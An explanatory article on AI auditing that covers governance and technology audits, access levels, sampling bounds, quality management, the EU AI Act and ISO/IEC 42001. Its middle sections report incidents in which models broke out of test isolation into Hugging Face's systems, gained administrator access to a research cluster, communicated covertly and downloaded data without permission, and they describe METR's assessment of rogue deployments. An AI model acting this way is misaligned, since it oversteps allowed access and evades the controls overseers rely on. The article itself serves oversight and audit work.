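# Governance audits and technology audits of AI: what each examines, what each can show, and why training data must be checked at the source

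## What an audit is and what it needs

An audit of artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic and independent examination of an AI system, or of an organisation that builds or uses one. An auditor gathers evidence, judges it against stated criteria and reports the result. Mökander's review *Auditing of AI* (2023) describes several groups that can use such reports: regulators checking whether a system meets the law, companies looking for risks in their own technology, and outsiders deciding how to deal with a company. A governance audit examines the organisation and a technology audit examines the technical system, but both have the same parts, and auditors draw conclusions from samples in the same way.

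### The parts of an audit

The modern history of auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements so that investors could hold the managers of large firms to account. The current general reference is *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the auditee fulfils the audit criteria.

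An audit defined this way has five parts. The auditor is the person or team that does the work, and should be independent of the activity being audited. The auditee is the organisation, or part of one, that is audited. Even when the audit examines software, an organisation is usually responsible for that software. The criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence against, such as a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. The evidence is the records, statements and other information that are relevant to the criteria and can be verified. The conclusion is the overall result the auditor reports after weighing all the findings.

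Suppose a developer (the organisation that trains a model) has a rule that a second engineer must approve every change before it goes live. That rule is the criterion, and without it an auditor would have no standard for judging the approval records. An outside auditor picks sixty of last year's changes, reads the approval log for each and interviews the engineers. Two changes lack a second approval, which is a finding. The auditor might conclude that the developer mostly follows its rule but has no safeguard for urgent fixes, and would report this to the board in writing.

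People often use the word "audit" for activities that lack some of these parts. A test, for example, is one way of obtaining evidence, as are observation and measurement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. A score of 82% on a set of medical questions is an evaluation result. It becomes part of an audit once somebody independent has checked it and compared it with the score that a rule requires or the developer promised. A certificate is a formal statement that a product or organisation conforms to a standard. ISO treats certification as one of several purposes of an audit, and an audit can end in a report without a certificate.

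An audit also needs something to examine. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, use "auditability" to mean the conditions that make an independent check possible, such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They distinguish it from transparency (whether information about the system is available) and explainability (whether people can understand how it reaches its decisions). A system may do badly on both and still be auditable if its developer kept good records. However, many developers regard documenting their data as slow and optional, and an auditor cannot later recreate records that the developer never made.

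### Three source traditions

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces AI auditing to three older practices. IT auditors assess whether a technology company's software development and quality management procedures are adequate. Computer scientists test and verify models to establish the properties of the models themselves. Product certifiers test consumer goods for safety and legal compliance before they go on sale. Each practice developed to examine something different, which helps explain why specialists can mean quite different things by "auditing".

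### How an AI product comes about

A developer first collects data, which for a language model is mostly text from the internet. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts this data well. In post-training, the developer adapts the model using much smaller sets of chosen examples and human ratings of its answers. The developer then evaluates what the model can do and where it fails, and decides whether to release it. The developer or another company builds an application around the model by adding prompts, filters, tools and data sources. A deployer uses that application in its own work or offers it to others. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. "Upstream" means earlier in this chain and "downstream" means later. The stages can overlap. Mökander and colleagues point to open models that people keep retraining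 and re-uploading after release, which makes it hard to decide when an audit is due.

### The choices every audit makes

ISO distinguishes internal from external audits. An internal, or first-party, audit is one that an organisation carries out on itself or commissions for its own use. An external audit is second-party if a customer or another interested party conducts it, and third-party if an independent auditing body or a regulator does. Internal auditors can see more, but Mökander and colleagues warn that they may collude with the people they examine, and that managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. External auditors have more credibility but usually less access, and they are not always independent. Brundage and colleagues recount that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore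 had an incentive to please a large client, and it was auditing work that it had helped to design.

The next choice is between a compliance audit, which compares the auditee with existing requirements, and a risk audit, which is an open-ended inquiry into what could go wrong and whether anybody has it under control. Financial auditors took up risk-based work in the 1980s, after more than a century of checking past transactions. Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance about large language models, because standards had yet to emerge and a single model serves too many purposes for any one sector's rules to cover.

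Developers have since written some of the missing rules in safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). A compliance review checks whether a company kept to its framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough for the risks at hand. A company can do well on compliance by promising little. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could confirm this claim, but the public would learn almost nothing. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

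An audit before release can prevent harm, but it cannot show what real users will do with the system. An audit after release can show this, but it will find some problems late. Audits can also be one-off or continuous. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking more often where things change faster, with periodic deep assessments of governance and safety culture, an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of the live system, whose behaviour can change within days. They found that, as of January 2026, outside assessments of leading AI systems were still one-off, and that it was unknown how long the results stayed valid.

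### Levels of access

An auditor's access limits what the auditor can conclude. The usual terms for access to the model come from software testing and range from black-box, the narrowest, to white-box, the widest. The table follows the definitions in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and adds access to the organisation.

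| Access | What the auditor can reach | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Does the system refuse a dangerous request? |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word or part of the model's intermediate calculations | Was the refusal a close call? |
| White-box | Weights and full technical detail, with the ability to train the model further | Can a little extra training undo the refusal? |
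| Organisational | Records, staff, decisions and premises | Who approved the release, and on what evidence? |

Mökander and colleagues use "white-box auditing" broadly, to mean the highest level of access of every kind, including access to facilities, documents and personnel. It is clearer to use "white-box access" only for the model and to treat organisational access separately, since a developer can grant either without the other. For example, an auditor might be able to study the model's weights but not interview the person who approved its release.

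Training data is the hardest item to classify by access level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically excludes it. Brundage and colleagues include it under white-box access in their glossary, but an appendix lists it under "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and organisational material. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which also uses the term "outside-the-box", concludes that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless the auditor discloses the access and methods behind it. Because these terms are used inconsistently, a list of what the auditor actually examined is more useful than a label such as "white-box".

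*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every AI audit should include at least black-box access, even when auditors have deeper access, because querying the system under audit yields concrete evidence about it. In practice, outside evaluators have often had little more than this. Brundage and colleagues report that, up to January 2026, they rarely if ever received training data or model internals. Time can be just as limited. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both access and time affect the level of assurance, meaning the confidence that a reader can reasonably place in the audit's conclusion.

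### What a clean sample can prove

No auditor can read every record or try every input. As ISO observes, audits have finite time and resources, so their evidence generally rests on samples. The same reasoning applies to approval logs and chatbot answers, and it is clearest when the sample contains no failures.

Let p be the true failure rate, for instance the share of changes that went live without a second approval. A single random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. Setting that probability at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

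p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

With n = 59, the bound is about 5%, so an auditor who draws 59 changes at random and finds a second approval for every one can say with 95% confidence that no more than about one change in twenty lacked it. With n = 3,000, the bound falls to about 0.1%, and each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many draws. Even 0.1% may be a lot, because a service that answers a million requests a day could still have up to a thousand failures daily.

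Financial auditors have long used such figures. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from a guide for American accountants, gives an upper limit of 2.0% for 150 items without a deviation and 1.0% for 300. One deviation among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. Some bodies add a margin. The US housing department, HUD, tells auditors to draw at least 65 items where the formula requires only 59, and says its table does not replace professional judgement.

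The bound depends on two assumptions. One is that the sample is random. If the developer chooses which approval records to hand over, the bound no longer applies, however many records there are. The same problem arises when the auditor writes the questions for a chatbot. Three thousand clean answers then support a bound only for questions of that sort, and actual users, some of them looking for weaknesses, may ask other kinds.

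The other assumption is that the auditor recognises a failure on seeing it. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, says that the evaluation of a sample covers only whether existing errors are proportionately represented in it, not how the auditor treats them. A forged approval looks like a real one in the log, and a wrong medical answer can be as well written as a correct one. If a reviewer notices only half of the failures, finding none in a sample of 3,000 supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. The sample supports no bound on the rate of failures that the reviewer has no means of noticing.

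## The difference between auditing an organisation and auditing a technology

Mökander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI audit. A governance audit examines an organisation that designs or deploys AI systems, including its software development and quality management processes, its incentives, and how it allocates roles and responsibilities. A technology audit examines the properties of a technical system. The auditor may review the model's architecture, check the system against its specification (a written statement of what it is for and how it should behave), or query it many times and study the outputs.

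Governance audits and technology audits are also called process-oriented and technology-oriented audits. Some writers use the terms "broad" and "narrow" auditing, which match this distinction less closely. Narrow auditing means giving a system different inputs and assessing its outputs, so an engineer who only reads the architecture is doing a technology audit but not a narrow one. Verma and colleagues describe broad auditing as an examination of the corporate governance behind AI development. Mökander and colleagues also take the broad view, but allow the subject of an audit to be a system, an organisation, a process or any combination of these.

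Auditing an organisation differs from auditing a technology in what the auditor examines, not in the criteria used. A legal audit, for example, can check both an AI system and the process that produced it against the same regulation.

### The three-layer scheme

A language model has no single purpose until somebody builds an application with it. Mökander and colleagues therefore divide technology audits into model audits and application audits, which make three layers together with governance audits.

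| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's procedures, accountability and quality management | Facilities, documents and staff, as well as training data and methods | A full report to managers and directors, usually confidential, with extracts for law enforcers and downstream developers |
| Model audit | The model's capabilities and limitations, after initial training and before release | The model's parameters, training data and training objectives, but not the organisation | A report on the model's properties and limits, for redesign and for companies building on it |
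| Application audit | Whether a product's purpose is legal and what effects the product has | Often only inputs, outputs and public information | Results published at least in summary, and logs of the product's effects |

"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" proposes mandatory governance and model audits for every developer of large language models, and more selective application audits. Its definition of a governance audit includes organisations that deploy AI, but the scheme requires one only for developers. The paper considers adding governance audits for downstream companies but suggests these would be hard to carry out because so many scattered companies build on the same models. A hospital could therefore have its chatbot audited without anyone examining how the hospital decides when to overrule it.

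*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) still uses the same three levels and argues that they differ greatly in how far anybody can audit them. Few regulatory mechanisms can impose deep, verifiable audits at the governance level. Developers mostly regulate themselves there, and outsiders have trouble judging how thorough or truthful their internal reviews are.

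*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the field into model, system and governance levels. The system level covers the controls around a model, such as access restrictions, logging, monitoring and incident response, which the three-layer scheme does not treat separately. According to the paper, audit results about models go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards, and results about governance last longest, because reporting lines and decision rights seldom change.

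Mökander and colleagues match their audit layers to six risk areas from Weidinger and others. They assign malicious use, such as fraud and personalised scams, to governance audits because a developer can limit it through licence terms and access controls. They assign misinformation to model audits, which can measure how truthful a model is across many questions. They assign discrimination mainly to application audits because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction, although a model audit may find a cause in the training data. Application audits also cover harms from how people interact with a system, such as relying too much on a chatbot that sounds human.

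The paper's summary lists information hazards, which include leaks of private data, under model audits, but its detailed account spreads them over all three layers. A governance audit can check how the developer selected and curated its training data, and a model audit can test how easily somebody could extract that data from the model. Only an application audit can reveal the risk that a product correctly infers something sensitive about its user.

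The sixth area combines automation and environmental harms. Application audits are supposed to consider effects on the natural environment, but no layer of auditing covers automation. A model that does a translator's job well is working correctly, and Mökander and colleagues think social and political reform is a better response to job losses than auditing.

### A test for sorting findings

Many things that auditors examine have both a human and a technical side, so it is easier to sort the findings than the things examined. A finding belongs to a governance audit if a fact about what people did would overturn it, and to a technology audit if a fact about what the system contains or does would overturn it. For example, the finding that no second engineer approved a change belongs to a governance audit, because discovering a mislaid approval record would overturn it but running the software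 would not. The finding that a chatbot gives the wrong dose for children belongs to a technology audit, because it depends on the chatbot's answers, whatever its developers approved.

Technical evidence can support a finding about an organisation. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the second, auditors would rerun some of a developer's own evaluations to verify that staff conducted them as described. The reruns are technical work, but they could show that staff misreported the original results, which would be a finding about the staff's conduct.

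#### A training dataset

If an auditor reports that a tenth of the documents in a training dataset are in Spanish, that is a technology finding, because someone could check it by recounting the documents. Whether the developer had permission to use them is a governance question, because it depends on what people did, and the proof may be in contracts outside the dataset. Mökander and colleagues make a similar distinction. They put procedures for obtaining and curating data under governance audits but say that model audits often need to review the data too, because models reflect its biases. Verma and colleagues mention a proposal to make data audits a separate category.

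The claim that the developer's cleaning process removed all personal data is about both the organisation and the technology. A log showing that staff skipped the process would overturn it, as would a single private phone number left in the files. A finding about the data doesn't settle how the model behaves, however. Mökander and colleagues note that biased data can sometimes help a model to recognise bias and, with further training, to avoid it.

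#### A system prompt

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company places ahead of every conversation with its application. People write it in ordinary language, so it looks like a company policy, but it also works as part of the software. An auditor can make technology findings by reading the live prompt to check whether it tells a bank's assistant to recommend the bank's own loans, and by querying the assistant to check whether it does so. Whether anybody in the compliance department approved the wording and whether the bank meant to steer its customers are governance findings, even if the prompt is the best evidence of the bank's intention.

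#### The developer's own evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests that a developer runs on its models. A finding about the suite can concern the tests or the people who use them. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever correctly solved 198 of the suite's 898 tasks. The models rarely gave up on such tasks, and some turned to increasingly risky methods. The figure of 198 is a technology finding because it can be checked against the earlier logs, where a single correct answer to one of those tasks would disprove it. Whether staff should have noticed the pattern and set a stopping rule is a question for an audit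 of the organisation.

The software that marks a model's work also needs checking. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. An automated grader did not consistently flag this behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. An auditor could measure how often the grader makes such errors by giving it cases with known answers. Gomez and colleagues likewise place the validity of evaluations at the model level. But the broader claim that a developer's evaluations would catch dangerous behaviour depends on people as well as technology, because the grader must flag the behaviour and someone must read its report.

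#### A misuse filter with human reviewers

Some misuse filters combine software that flags suspicious requests with people who decide whether to block them. Suppose the software flags 90% of dangerous requests and the reviewers block 80% of the dangerous requests that reach them. The filter then stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of dangerous requests. An auditor can check the 90%, which is a technology finding, by sending known dangerous requests, but needs a sample of the reviewers' decisions to check the 80%, which is a governance finding.

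The 72% depends on both the software and the reviewers' work, so an auditor who measures only the combined rate cannot tell the company which part to repair. The two rates can also affect each other. If engineers make the software flag more requests, reviewers have less time for each and may miss more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says more generally that failures can come from how subsystems fit together, and it lists human-AI interaction as a separate target for audits.

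#### An unreleased model used inside the company

Mökander and colleagues propose auditing models before release, so a model the developer never intends to release could go unaudited. But they say governance audits should examine the safeguards on high-risk projects that a developer would rather not discuss in public.

OpenAI had built the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident for research, and was running it with fewer safeguards than its products have. The model's ability to break into outside systems is a finding about technology. OpenAI also reports that in late May an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between models and forbidden internet access, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. No test of the model could have shown this, because it is a finding about people. Axios' *OpenAI saw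 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Judging the overall risk from an internal model requires findings about both the company and the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot by an independent evaluator, assessed whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. Means and motive are largely properties of the models, while opportunity also depends on how the company restricts and monitors them. METR concluded that the models could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

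METR had access to the models' raw written reasoning and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. But any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and companies could redact information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The report is therefore good evidence that an evaluator can study models and company practices together, but weaker evidence about how any one company compares with the rest.

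### When an audit is right about the part and wrong about the whole

An auditor can sort the findings correctly and still have looked in the wrong place. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by judging a company's overall risk from only one part of the company, or from a simplified picture of it. They describe four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A developer has many models at once, including experimental versions, versions customised for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks. It was available inside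 Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Even a fully accurate audit of Anthropic's public models during those weeks could have missed it.

Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the audit or differs from the version that the auditor tested, even if the model itself stays the same. For example, an auditor might test a shopping assistant in May and find that it cannot spend a customer's money. If the company connects the assistant to a payment service in June, anyone who relies on the audit in July will wrongly believe that the assistant still cannot spend money. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a relaxed filter threshold, or a new rule about which model handles which request, can materially change the risk.

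A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts seems safe on its own. OpenAI describes a case in which a model designed for long tasks took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. An approval system that judges one action at a time could pass every test of single actions and still allow such a sequence. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model on its own is worrying.

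The last error is a mismatch of security boundaries, in which an auditor examines a well-defended boundary while a weaker one protects something more valuable. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. In the July incident, OpenAI's models gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, but its customer data and products were unaffected. An audit limited to product security could have given a correct, favourable result without covering the cluster.

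Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis and examine its models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. This is broader than a governance audit, since someone who reads every policy and interviews every manager but never tests a model has also examined only part of the company. A governance audit can also suffer from portfolio blindness if it covers the approval process for public releases but leaves out internal research. Brundage and colleagues say that abstraction errors are not rare, but they argue from examples and do not estimate how often the errors occur. They warn persuasively about what an audit can miss, but do not say which parts an auditor with limited time should examine first.

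### Is the line artificial?

Abstraction errors raise a more basic doubt about whether the organisation and the technology can be separated. If risk comes from the way people, software and procedures interact, a company and its technology may form a single sociotechnical system, and any line between them would be artificial. For instance, the threshold of a misuse filter is a number in the software, but it is also someone's decision about how much work to send to the reviewers.

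*Applied and Filtered* (2026) reviews a substantial literature that criticises testing components in isolation. In one work it cites, audits of facial recognition in policing showed that a system can meet technical criteria but fail broader requirements for its use in society. *Applied and Filtered* also reports an audit of a public employment agency that covered the whole recruitment process. That audit used operational records collected over time and measured how much an evaluation of the model alone would have missed. Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power also treat safety as something that emerges from a complex system of people and machines.

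Mökander and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the boundaries between their audits "overlap and can be drawn in multiple ways" and using training data as their example. They keep the distinction because it helps auditors identify the different risks that language models pose.

The distinction also has practical uses. Mökander and colleagues observe that governance auditors need to understand corporate governance and communicate well with staff, model auditors need technical skill in evaluation, and application auditors usually need to know the field where the product is used. One firm may not have all of these abilities. The audits also differ in the access they require and in how soon their results go out of date. The objection is a good reason not to judge the whole by auditing only the organisation or only the technology, but an auditor can accept it and still record which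 findings concern people and which concern the system.

The distinction also matters when fixing a problem. Researchers found that commercial systems for classifying gender in photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their systems after the results came out, which Mökander and colleagues take as a sign that the main cause was poor risk management rather than a limit of the technology. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from audit experience, attributing discrimination in real systems to the lack of any process that required a fairness check before deployment. A technology audit could have identified which error rates to reduce, but an auditor would have had to examine the companies to find out why nobody had measured those rates before the products went on sale.

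## Auditing software development and quality management

A quality management system is the documented procedures an organisation uses to plan, check, record and correct its work. An auditor examines whether the procedures are sound and whether staff follow them. At the companies whose products misclassified darker-skinned women, for example, an auditor would have looked for a rule requiring staff to compare error rates between groups before a sale, and then for the results of those comparisons.

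### From choosing data to correcting mistakes

The auditor can follow the order in which the developer works. For data, the auditor looks for a dated approval of each dataset that states who approved it and for what purpose. The approval must also identify the exact files, for instance by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. An approval for "web text, spring collection" proves little, because nobody can tell a year later which files it covered.

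Approval of a training run should come before the run starts and state the run's size, data and purpose. The auditor can compare the approval's date with the records of the scheduling software that assigns work to the developer's computers. Those records also show runs for which nobody sought approval.

Version control software keeps every earlier version of a file and records who changed it and when. An auditor can test a developer's version control by picking a past date and asking the developer to identify the weights, system prompt, filter settings and code that were live that day, and who approved each change from the day before. A developer that cannot do this will also struggle to investigate a complaint about what its product did on that date.

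For evaluations, the auditor needs to know when staff chose the tests and pass marks. A plan dated before the results shows that nobody moved the pass mark afterwards. A complete log of test runs, including failed and repeated ones, shows whether the team reported all of them. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

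Release criteria are the conditions a model must meet before it is released. Who may stop a release is a separate question about roles. The main record is the release decision, along with the evidence available at the time and any exceptions managers granted. The auditor also checks that the released version is the one that was tested.

An incident record should state when the problem was first reported, who was informed and when it was repaired. Early warnings at OpenAI failed to reach the leaders handling the July 2026 security incident, and such timestamps could have shown where the warnings stopped. The auditor can also take a handful of customer complaints and check whether each one reached the incident register.

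Corrective action means removing the cause of a failure as well as repairing the damage. If somebody changed a system prompt unseen, for example, corrective action would include restoring the old prompt and revoking the permission that let them change it unseen. The proof consists of an analysis of the cause, a changed procedure and a later check that the change worked. Auditors often find the analysis and the new procedure but no later check, since people lose interest in an incident once it is over.

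### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers publish some of this information in standard documents. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and others proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators record why and how they assembled it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and others proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by relevant groups of people. A system card covers a model and its safeguards, and usually reports the safety tests the developer ran before release. Mökander and colleagues list all three among the tools for making AI development more transparent.

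System cards, model cards and datasheets can together form an audit trail, a chain of records that lets an auditor trace a result to its origin. The system card must identify the model version, that version's model card must identify the datasets, and each dataset's datasheet must identify the files and the approval. If the system card reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, the auditor can trace that figure to the evaluation log, the version tested and the person who accepted the result.

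The chain often breaks because a card covers a family of models, or because the developer updates the product without updating the card. The cards are also self-reported summaries. Homewood and colleagues group system cards with blog posts and press releases among the sources that offer the least assurance of what a company actually does, so a card is best treated as a list of claims to check.

### Whether a control would work, and whether it did

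An internal control is a procedure meant to make sure a process follows its rules, such as requiring a second person's approval. It has design effectiveness if it would work when followed, and operating effectiveness if people did follow it throughout the period under audit. When accountants issue SOC 2 reports on technology companies, a Type 1 report covers design at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers operation over several months.

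Suppose a developer changed its system prompts 4,000 times last year and requires two approvals for each change. The auditor starts with the design of the approval process and follows a single change from draft to live product. If the person who wrote the change can count as one of the two approvers, a perfect record of double approval shows only that one other person approved each change. If an administrator can make a prompt live without any approval, the rule depends on that person choosing to follow it. The auditor can test for this by trying to release an unapproved change in a copy of the system.

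If the design is sound, the auditor draws 59 of the 4,000 changes at random and reads the approvals for each. Even if all 59 were approved, the 5% bound for a clean sample of that size means that about 200 of the 4,000 changes could still lack an approval, which is more than most readers of a clean report would assume.

If the auditor finds one exception in the sample of 59, the best estimate of the failure rate becomes 1/59, or 1.7%, which is about 68 changes in the year. The upper bound rises to 7.8%, or about 310 changes, so an auditor who had planned to accept a rate of up to 5% can no longer conclude that the rate is within that limit. To support the 5% limit, the auditor would have needed a sample of 93 with no more than one exception.

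An auditor who responds to one exception by drawing another 34 changes, and passes the developer if they are all clean, gives the developer a second chance. A developer whose true failure rate is 5% would pass the original test slightly less than 5% of the time, but would pass about 7.5% of the time if the auditor always extended the sample this way. An auditor who wants this option should plan for it and choose larger samples from the start. The auditor should also consider what the exception was, because a missing approval matters less for a spelling correction than for a change that deleted a safety instruction.

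These figures cover only the changes in the log. Suppose staff made another 200 changes directly on the live system without logging them. Nearly 5% of the year's changes would then have bypassed the rule, and the auditor could read all 4,000 log entries without finding any of the 200.

To find unlogged changes, the auditor has to start from the live system. Software can record the hash of the live prompt every few minutes, and the auditor can then check each hash against the approved versions. Occasional snapshots are less reliable because a change that lasts three hours can fall between them. The people who change the prompts must not be able to alter the record.

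Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If just one of the 4,000 changes was malicious and somebody logged it, a sample of 59 has a 1.5% chance of including it. Auditors can rely much less on sampling when a control is built into the software. For example, if the system blocks any prompt that lacks two approvals from being published, the auditor can test the block and confirm that nobody switched it off during the year.

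### What Article 17 of the AI Act requires

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system and to document it in written policies, procedures and instructions. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists thirteen items that the quality management system must include. The last column gives examples of evidence an auditor might request, which the Act does not prescribe.

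| Item | What the provider must have | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the law, including how it assesses conformity and manages modifications | Rules for deciding when a change needs a new assessment |
| (b) | Procedures for design, and for controlling and verifying it | Design reviews with the objections raised |
| (c) | Procedures for development, quality control and quality assurance | Code reviews and rejected changes |
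| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | Dated test plans and complete run logs |
| (e) | The technical specifications and standards it applies, and other means of compliance where standards fall short | A list matching each legal requirement to a standard or test |
| (f) | Procedures for data management, from acquisition and labelling to storage and retention | Dataset approvals, datasheets and deletion records |
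| (g) | The risk management system that Article 9 requires | A risk register with decisions and dates |
| (h) | Monitoring of the system once it is on the market | Monitoring reports and the changes they led to |
| (i) | Procedures for reporting serious incidents | The time between discovery and report |
| (j) | Procedures for communicating with authorities, customers and others | Correspondence and replies |
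| (k) | Record-keeping for all relevant documents and information | Retrieval of an old record on request |
| (l) | Management of resources, including security of supply | Staffing plans and arrangements for losing a supplier |
| (m) | An accountability framework for managers and other staff | Named responsibilities for each item above |

Providers may implement these items in proportion to their size, but must still reach the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. Article 17 sets no error rate, and requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight, are in other articles. A finding that a provider meets Article 17 therefore covers only its procedures.

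The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have turned Article 17 into a more detailed standard, EN 18286, on how AI providers should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a clearer way for companies to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17.

The standard, EN 18286, was late. The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that they approved EN 18286 in June 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published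 the Commission's decision.

The Act presumes that a provider who conforms to a harmonised standard meets the corresponding requirements, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. For EN 18286, this presumption covers only the quality management requirements. As of October 2026, it was the only harmonised standard under the Act, and standards on other matters were still in development. Providers have time to prepare, because the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas of use apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

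### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Companies outside the scope of Article 17 can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is broader than a quality management system and covers the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. The organisation must define the system's scope, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

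An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and supplier relations. The organisation states which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. It also sets its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept, within any legal limits. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one releases a model that the other would have withheld.

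ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies, which normally carry out a full audit every three years and smaller surveillance audits in between. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It covers, for example, what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. Certifiers can differ in how competently they apply the same standard, so a buyer should check that a national accreditation body has approved the certifier for this work.

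A valid certificate shows that a certifier examined the management system within a stated scope and found that it conformed to the standard, but not that a particular model is accurate, safe, unbiased or lawful. The certifier may have looked at a model's test records as examples of the process at work, but does not have to test the model. The scope may also leave out some products or offices, including the team whose model the buyer plans to use.

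An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the standard is not harmonised under the Act. And a certificate that lasts three years is poorly suited to software that changes weekly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. A merger or the departure of a safety team, for example, could make an old certificate misleading.

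### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

Developers of the most capable models also have their own safety frameworks to follow. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to having outsiders review whether they do so. Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer could check this.

The reviewer first needs information, which the paper divides into structural, procedural, operational and technical sources. Suppose a company has promised in its framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show who is responsible for the tests. Procedural sources include the instructions for testing and the emails approving the results. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and observation of meetings, show how the work is normally done. Technical sources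 include the test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the model.

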